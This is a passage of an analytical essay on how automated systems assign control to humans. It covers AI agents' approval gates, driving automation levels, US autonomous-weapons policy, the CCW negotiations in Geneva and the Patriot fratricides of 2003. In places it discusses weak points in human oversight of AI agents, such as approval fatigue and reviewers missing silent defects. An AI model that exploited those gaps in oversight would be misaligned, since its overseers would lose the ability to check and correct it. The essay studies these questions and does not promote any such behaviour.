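# Backup humans and required humans: how weapons, vehicles and software agents assign control and responsibility

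## Two roles for the person behind an automated system

An automated system does a job that a person would otherwise do, such as steering a car or paying an invoice. Most of these systems still have a person somewhere behind them. This arrangement is usually called human oversight, which covers any means by which people watch, check, correct or override what the system does. Lawmakers and companies rely on it heavily. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk AI. They also note that AI agents, which are software built on a language model that carries out a job in many steps, are commonly built to ask for the user's approval along the way.

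The person behind an automated system can have either of two roles. A backup human can step in, or gets a signal to step in, while the system otherwise acts on its own. A required human has to keep supplying something, perhaps a command or only attention, before the system can proceed, or can lawfully proceed. For example, a bank clerk who can cancel a transfer within the hour is a backup human, while one who must click to release each transfer is a required human.

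### What the system does if the person does nothing

The two roles differ in what the system does when the person does nothing. If it waits or stops safely, its design requires the person, and if it carries on, the person is a backup in terms of how the system operates.

The idea has a precedent in robotics. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, asked whether a machine that sometimes needs help can cope if its operator doesn't respond in time. He called a state "live" if the machine can still reach its goal from there, with human help if necessary, and a "dead end" if no help can rescue it. A strong semi-autonomous system includes human help in its planning and always keeps itself in a safe state, provided that help comes eventually, while a weak one doesn't guarantee this. The Mars rover Curiosity, his example of waiting, enters a safe mode when it detects certain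 irregularities, keeps its battery charged and waits for engineers on Earth to make a new plan. The rover can sit still for days, but a car at motorway speed can't wait for help that way, so its practical options are to stop or carry on.

The test only works for a named action, because an agent may need a person for one step but not for the rest of its work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software agents, includes an approval gate that saves the details of a risky action, sends a request to an approver and suspends the action until the answer comes. The agent continues with other tasks so that one unanswered request doesn't freeze the whole session. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a human who is shared among many tasks and only sometimes available. A question stays pending until that human answers it, while the agent continues with whatever work doesn't depend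 on the answer.

The person's role also depends on timing. Some cars drive themselves until they signal that the user must take over. Before the signal, the user is a backup, because the car drives the same way if they do nothing. What the car does when nobody answers the signal is a separate fact, and often the more important one for safety.

### Required by design and required by rule

A human is required by design if the system stops or waits without them, and required by rule if a law, contract or manual demands their attention. The system may well keep running without that attention. As the grid shows, either requirement can exist without the other.

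| | Required by rule | Not required by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required by design | Engineer of a US locomotive with an alerter: no response, and the train brakes to a stop | Owner of a robot vacuum cleaner trapped in a corner: no response, and it stays there |
| Not required by design | Test driver in Google's self-driving car, California, 2015: no response, and the car drives on | Passenger in a driverless car with an emergency stop lever: no response, and the car drives on |

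The clearest case is the alerter, a device in the cab that monitors whether the engineer is working the controls. Under *49 CFR 229* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, alarms sound and flash if the engineer is inactive, and the brakes stop the train if the engineer then neither moves a control nor resets the device. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the time allowed in seconds is 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds, so an engineer at 60 mph has about 40 seconds. Before a train leaves its initial terminal, the crew must test the device by letting the warning cycle run out so that the brakes apply.

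The Google car is in the opposite corner of the grid. Zilberstein reported that it could complete an entire trip alone, but California's motor vehicle department still required a steering wheel, brake pedals and a test driver able to take control at any time. The car could keep moving whether or not that person paid attention, so inattention could go unnoticed until something went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues make a related complaint about AI agents, that users are told in guidelines and interface messages to review and double-check but mostly lack the tools to do it well.

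### In, on and out of the loop

The older vocabulary for all this is the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The three-way version became common in the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, gives these definitions:

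- A weapon with a human *in* the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- A weapon with a human *on* the loop does so under the eye of an operator who can override it.
- A weapon with a human *out of* the loop needs no human input at all.

An "in-the-loop" weapon holds its fire if the operator doesn't respond, so it requires a human by design. The human is a backup for an "on-the-loop" weapon, which can still fire without a response. Human Rights Watch, however, treats an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that it hardly counts.

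DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". His best example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for how much the human has to contribute.

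The meaning of "human in the loop" has also drifted. Mitchell and colleagues trace its current use to three separate sources: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies the phrase to a person who can review and steer a computer-using agent as it works. Under the weapons definitions, that person could easily count as "on the loop" instead.

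DiNapoli's objection still partly applies to the no-response test, because someone has to specify which action the test is about. Once they have, the answer is a fact about the machine that anyone with access can check. With cruise control on, a car holds its speed if the driver does nothing, but it doesn't steer, so the driver is a backup for speed and a required human for steering.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can therefore require the user to agree to every step that even a very capable agent takes. The paper describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver is involved only when the agent can't resolve something alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer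 can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

### Driving Levels 2, 3 and 4

Car engineers have a more exact scheme, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that it is still the most common scheme, despite complaints that it is unclear to its audience.

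The levels depend on who drives and who handles the "fallback", the response when something fails or when the car leaves the conditions its maker designed the feature for. The fallback may end in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver watches the road, supervises the feature and handles the fallback. Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt if the driver shows no sign of supervising, but J3016 doesn't require this and other cars don't do it. The driver has the same duty in every Level 2 car, but what happens when they neglect it depends on the model.

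At Level 3 the car does all of the driving within its limits. The user doesn't have to supervise but must be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. The system then keeps driving for at least several seconds (national laws set their own takeover times). In case the user ignores the request, the car may have a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lamps on.

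At Level 4 the car handles the fallback and reaches the minimal risk condition without help, so its user may be asleep. Tellis reduced these differences to yes-or-no questions in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, written for a research project of six carmakers. Does the driver have to supervise the feature in normal operation? If so, a feature that both steers and controls speed is Level 2. If not, does the feature rely on the driver to take over when it isn't operating normally? If it does, it is Level 3, and otherwise it is Level 4 or 5.

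The border between Levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition. A January 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that if any stop counts, a Level 3 car that halts in a live traffic lane when its user fails to respond meets the definition of Level 4, which eliminates Level 3 as a separate category. The post proposes an "expected" minimal risk condition, which is a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or a fault in a part of the vehicle other than its driving system, prevents it. A Level 4 developer, unlike a Level 3 developer, promises that the vehicle will reach that condition. The distinction also matters for the test, since a car that stops has not necessarily stopped safely.

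A level also reflects the intent of the manufacturer, which assigns it. No set of tests can conclusively verify a level, and SAE International describes the levels as "technical rather than legal". Under J3016, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user", and a test car with a Level 4 feature remains Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it on every trip. The level alone therefore doesn't show what the law requires of the person in the seat or what that person is actually doing.

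### A worked example with 1,000 payments

A required human is safer than a backup only in some cases. The example below uses simple arithmetic and invented numbers to show which ones.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments in a day and 10 of them are wrong. Let *s* be the share of the wrong payments that reach a person in time, and *c* the share of those that the person catches, here 90%. The number of errors that get through is then 10 × (1 − *s* × *c*).

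| Arrangement | Errors the person sees in time | Catch rate | Errors that get through | If the person does nothing all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person must approve every payment | 10 | 90% | 1 | Nothing goes out |
| Person can veto, but looks at only half in time | 5 | 90% | 5.5 | 1,000 go out, 10 wrong |
| Agent hands over only the 30% of errors it recognises | 3 | 90% | 7.3 | 997 go out, 7 wrong |
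| Person must approve every payment, and the volume cuts the catch rate | 10 | 15% | 8.5 | Nothing goes out |

(The handover row assumes that the agent never holds back a correct payment and that the three it does hold wait for an answer.)

Requiring a human to approve every action is clearly better when the approver is fresh and careful. But 1,000 approvals in a day is a lot, and an approver who catches only 15% of errors lets more through than a system that hands over three doubtful cases. Handing over catches 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%, of the errors, so requiring approval is better only while the approver catches more than 27%. To do better than the veto, the approver must catch more than 45%.

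The backup arrangements are also limited, because even a perfect reviewer can't catch errors that never reach them. The handover therefore lets through at least 7 errors and the veto at least 5. The last column shows that when the human doesn't respond, 990 good payments are held up in the system that requires a human, while bad payments go out in those that use one as a backup.

How far the catch rate falls depends on the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. The study doesn't support the 15% figure specifically, but it suggests that a reviewer's confidence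 is a poor guide to the catch rate. Agents that are about equally accurate on their own can also need different amounts of human review. The same survey cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Kinds of legal responsibility

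When an error does get through, the law has several ways of assigning it to someone, and they ask different things about the human.

To convict someone of a crime, the state usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they did something the law forbids, and did it with a blameworthy state of mind such as intent or recklessness. For some offences, serious carelessness is enough. A convicted person can be sent to prison.

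Negligence is a civil claim for money. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or business, and so caused the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce expects most liability for harm from AI to depend on negligence by someone who developed, deployed or operated the system.

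Product liability falls on those who make or supply a defective product. The defect may be in the design, or it may be a missing warning about how people will use the product. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability without proof of fault when a defective product causes physical harm, but how the Act applies to IT systems is unclear. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Union has already overhauled its own product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853.

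Strict liability means liability without fault, and the UK's product liability rules are one example. A careful company can still have to pay, because the claimant doesn't need to prove carelessness.

A principal's liability for an agent is unusual because the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts, may have to pay without having done anything. The familiar case is vicarious liability, under which a blameless employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work, including negligent use of AI. This rule is hard to apply to a software agent. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, another law firm's summary of the taskforce's draft, explains that AI has no legal personality and so can't be responsible for harm, which leaves the claimant to rely on the contract, if there is one, or on negligence. If every human involved was reasonably careful, nobody may be liable. In July 2025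 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI that recognises this gap. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the paper's description of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for the harm an AI system causes.

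## United States weapons policy and the treaty talks in Geneva

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive applies to the department's own commands, agencies and staff, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the weapon is. This makes it fairly easy to ask of each category what happens if the operator does nothing.

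The directive excludes some weapons that can kill without a human decision at the time, such as mines. It also excludes cyber tools and autonomous systems that aren't weapons.

### The three categories

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the missile. The operator is a required human for target selection, because the weapon has nothing to attack unless the operator selects a target.

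The operator may have no further role after launch. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target with their own seeker. The directive relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to make it likely that only selected targets are within the seeker's range when it switches on. If another vehicle has since driven into that area, the definition does not require a second decision before the missile strikes.

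An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets with no further input once somebody has activated it. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is a subtype, which lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires. The operator is therefore a backup human, and the directive counts the weapon as autonomous even if someone watches it the whole time. (The Congressional Research Service contrasts autonomous weapons with supervised ones, which is easier to follow, but the directive's own definition includes both.)

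| Category | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the specific group | No target, so no strike; after launch the weapon may carry on alone | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can end an engagement | The weapon selects and fires | Needed, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
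| Autonomous, with no supervisor | Activates the weapon | The weapon selects and fires | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The same rule applies to all three when an operator doesn't respond. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. An autonomous weapon can therefore continue without a response while it is within those limits, but should stop when it reaches them.

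### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known phrase requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 US government paper called the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of the same weapon. The US mission to the United Nations had explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, in a statement included in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security.

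According to the Congressional Research Service, the phrase in the directive requires human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, although news reports often describe it as a demand for human control of the weapon. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself as early as the 1990s. Suppose a commander checks that the only radars in a valley belong to the enemy and sends a Harpy there for an hour. The commander has exercised judgment, arguably at an appropriate level, even though nobody has approved an attack on any particular radar.

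So the phrase requires a human to be involved but doesn't specify at which step. It allows an operator to approve every shot or to stop monitoring the weapon after launch, provided that senior officials consider the arrangement appropriate for that weapon.

### The senior review and the weapons that skip it

Three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces can use the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

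At the first stage, officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They need more evidence at the second stage. For instance, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

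Four kinds of weapons are exempt from the review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The second is supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which arrive too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one. Patriot missile batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, are air defences of this general kind. The third is supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels, and the fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force.

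Having a backup human exempts a defensive weapon from senior approval. The directive requires that this person be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it sets no minimum time for them to notice and react.

The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a narrower exemption for local defence. It covered only crewed bases and platforms, and it excluded weapons that select humans as targets. The 2023 text similarly excludes them by limiting the exemption to weapons used against "materiel" targets, meaning military equipment. Under both versions, a weapon that targets people must go through the senior review, but these exclusions do not ban it.

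The directive contains no list of forbidden weapons, and the worst outcome for a proposed design is that reviewers reject it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, the waiver couldn't cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of new weapons.

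Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that the US has deployed one. This is compatible with the Congressional Research Service's statement that US policy doesn't prohibit these weapons, because three officials can approve one even though none has standing permission. Congress has responded with reporting requirements instead of a ban. The Pentagon must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and must notify Congress of any waiver.

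### A scattered tank formation

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. It excludes general classes and specific types of target, so neither "any tank" nor "any tank of this model" qualifies as a group.

Just Security tests this definition with a scenario in which reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for them individually would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order, and the Pentagon should specify how closely a group of targets must stay together.

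A tank moving across country at 30 km/h can be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres, or more if the tank keeps moving during the swarm's flight. Other tanks may be in that circle, perhaps including some that have surrendered.

The definition suggests dividing the cases by how the swarm finds its targets. If a sensor has followed each tank since the commander approved the attack, the swarm is still attacking vehicles that a person selected, even if they have moved. If the swarm looks for anything in the circle that resembles a tank, it is searching for a type of target, which the directive excludes even if the search area is small. But both swarms could have the same hardware and orders, and an operator watching from a distance might not know which method the software was using.

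### A drone that can do more than its operators allow

According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets without help, coordinate attacks as a swarm and carry out a whole mission while one operator supervises. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, so in practice forces use it more like a semi-autonomous weapon.

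The Altius is hard to classify partly because of the directive's wording. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select and engage targets alone, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that is *intended* to engage only targets an operator selects. A drone that can select and engage targets alone but is not permitted to do so fits both definitions. The review rules resolve some of this ambiguity by requiring senior approval for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but they too depend on which modes the weapon is "intended" to have.

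Just Security attributes the restriction on the Altius to both its design and its operating procedure, so both would require an operator. If only the procedure restricted the drone, it could still attack when someone ignored the procedure. In either case, a software update or a new order could turn the required human into a backup without any visible change to the aircraft.

### Changes in Washington during 2026

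These definitions became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over disputes that included the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. "Fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's categories. It could mean every weapon that the directive calls autonomous, including supervised defences against incoming missiles, or only weapons that nobody supervises. Two parties could therefore agree to keep a model out of fully autonomous weapons but disagree about which weapons that covers.

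A model such as Claude may also influence an attack from outside the weapon. Just Security describes "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using AI agents to plan and carry out multi-step military tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, the directive does not clearly cover this practice. Under the directive, an officer who picks a target from an AI agent's list has selected it, even if the choice took two seconds, and the missile then fired at that target is semi-autonomous.

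In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI and to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline was in September at the latest, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December. The secretary of defense must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of one before the public does.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put parts of the directive into law. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June and described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements to it. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected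 targets. The bill would also make the review process a legal requirement and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of these requirements make the human a backup, because a weapon can meet them and still fire if its supervisor does nothing. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft text will have legal force only if Congress enacts it.

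The Pentagon is also reorganising to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's separate drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new command needs authority from Congress, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The directive applies to all combatant commands, so it would bind this one too. But the command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces rapidly and at scale, and the more drones each operator controls, the less time they have to approve each drone's attacks.

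### Should a person approve every strike?

The main argument for requiring human approval is that a commander's information gets older once a weapon is launched. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where. A person who must approve the attack at the last moment has a chance to notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a vehicle is now full of civilians. If that person doesn't respond, the attack doesn't go ahead.

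The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a military objective while carrying troops, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike. The risk of such a change is much lower with tanks, warships and military radars, which are military by nature. People are the hardest case, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target them without a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded or surrendering fighters.

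It calls on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to targets that are military by nature. It does not call for human approval of every strike, however, so a weapon could still destroy a warship without a final human decision.

The first military reply is that requiring human approval can be too slow. If 30 missiles approach a ship within a minute, an operator who has to approve each interception gets two seconds per missile, which is hardly enough to read the screen. Requiring approval usually makes it safe for the operator to do nothing, but in this case the missiles hit the ship if the operator does nothing or approves too late.

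The other argument against requiring human approval is that communications can fail. An enemy can jam the radio link between an operator and a drone, and a drone that needs approval for each attack can then no longer attack. The Congressional Research Service says the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons is that they could operate where poor or absent links may stop traditional systems from working. It also cites a 2018 US government paper, which argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be true of particular weapons and is a reason to test them, but it doesn't establish that they work better without a human approver.

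In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue if they lost the signal. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without an operator. It can be hard to establish afterwards whether a drone acted autonomously. A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones without a data link against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded from this that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes that.

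The argument from speed is a good one for missile defence, where the targets are objects and delay is fatal, but it has little force when 20 minutes pass between sighting a tank formation and launching the drones. The argument from lost communications is harder to answer, because selecting targets early, as in Operation Spiderweb, works for aircraft parked on an airfield but not for tanks that have scattered since the operator chose them. Disagreement remains over moving targets beyond a reliable link, where the weapon must either hold its fire, which lets the enemy benefit from jamming, or select a target that no person has chosen.

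In 2012, Department of Defense policy barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if the aircraft or vehicle lost communications. The 2023 directive omits this rule. The omission has a limited effect, because a drone designed to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and should go to senior review. But reviewers now have to decide what the weapon must do when no operator can respond, which the 2012 policy had specified for designers.

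### "Meaningful human control" in Geneva

States have discussed the same question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, urged states to preserve it, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots also uses the phrase. It has no agreed definition either. Some supporters take it to mean that a human gives the final order to fire, while others take it to mean limits on where and against what a weapon may operate.

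The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, settled on a compromise between this and the American phrase: "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December 2025 (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), suggests how states should ensure it:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
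- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Users keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The list does not require approval for each strike. It doesn't require a backup human either, because the "and/or" would allow a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no radio link to comply. During a mission, the weapon clearly needs a person only for a significant change to the mission.

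In a November 2024 version of its text, the group included a prohibition on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the group had weakened this to a statement that such control was "needed" and that states "should" ensure it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of another passage, which called for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. It argued that human control isn't meaningful without those qualities. This seems right, at least for predictability, because a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do has little control over it. By the summer of 2026 the group's draft report again called for all four qualities,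 but, as the ICRC complained, it lacked the earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature.

The group also had to define the weapons under discussion. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record in September 2026 that the description of a lethal autonomous weapon depended on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. Under that test, the Altius would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its operators approve every attack. The Pentagon's definition uses the word "intended", which allows the Altius to be classed as semi-autonomous. But the chair's reading of target groups is close to the Pentagon's. A formation that military personnel have identified is a specific group, but a class of targets from which the system chooses is not.

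At the same session, Türkiye stated that nothing in the text should require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that references to control and judgement created no new legal standard. The group then adopted its report by consensus, which was possible partly because states could interpret the central phrase in such different ways.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was to decide the next step. A committee chair from Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft within one year. Many countries supported rules of some kind. On 29 October, 163 had voted for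 a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the conference. The legal news site Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of talks. A proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to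 both terms. By 3:30 both were gone, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so the countries that opposed a treaty mandate can block a treaty then too. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

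The campaigners' description of the text is more accurate. Although the new mandate gives the group a product to work on rather than just another round of discussion, it creates no duty to keep a human in any role. For at least two more years, only the general law of war and whatever rules each state imposes on itself will govern autonomous weapons.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

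Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. This duty applies to the supervisor of an autonomous weapon as well as to the operator who selects a target for a semi-autonomous one. The Department of Defense also holds its personnel responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. But the directive is a management document that sets no penalties and doesn't divide the blame between the officer who authorised a weapon and the operator who was supervising it.

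The law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The Geneva draft of December 2025 repeats this and adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapons they use. But a war crime, like most crimes, normally requires a guilty state of mind, and the argument about a "responsibility gap" starts from that requirement.

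Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian bus for an army truck and destroys it. The operator didn't choose the bus, and the commander ordered an attack on trucks. The programmers finished their work years earlier and didn't intend this. The weapon has no mind to be guilty and can't stand trial. A soldier who knowingly fired at the bus would be a war criminal, but here there may be no one to convict. Stop Killer Robots concludes in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

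The usual reply is command responsibility, the doctrine that makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies awkwardly to weapons because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone is not such a subordinate. A better reply is based on the commander's own decision to launch. The Geneva draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A commander has therefore done something wrong, even before the weapon fires, by sending it to a road that carries both buses and trucks while knowing it can't tell them apart.

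This reply covers reckless launches but not every case. If the commander took all reasonable care and the weapon still hit the bus, there may be no crime, just as there may be none when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake. A more distinctive problem with autonomous weapons is that several people may each know part of what went wrong. In the example of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would bear command responsibility if the swarm later broke the law. The commander approved a formation, the software picked the individual tanks, and perhaps only its developers knew how it would do so.

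A required approver would narrow the gap by identifying who approved each target. Whether that person deserves the blame depends on what they could see and how long they had, which was two seconds in the case of the 30 missiles. The draft Senate bill would help a court or an inquiry judge this by requiring the military to keep a weapon's target-selection data and logic, and to record failures and near misses in a central repository. Investigators could use those records to check what a commander had reason to know about the weapon before launching it.

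## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Later accounts, which the inquiries only partly support, say the first battery was in a mode where a person must order each shot. They say the second was in a mode where the system fires unless a person stops it, which Directive 3000.09 would now class as operator-supervised. In these accounts, a required human failed to prevent the first loss and a backup human failed to prevent the second.

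### How a battery classifies a track

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, explains that the Patriot computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery transmits the signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically with either an unencrypted code (Mode 1) or an encrypted one (Mode 4). A missing reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

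The label on a track determined what a crew could shoot at. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, Patriot crews in Iraq were not assigned to engage aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A friendly aircraft was mainly at risk if the software mistook it for one of these missiles.

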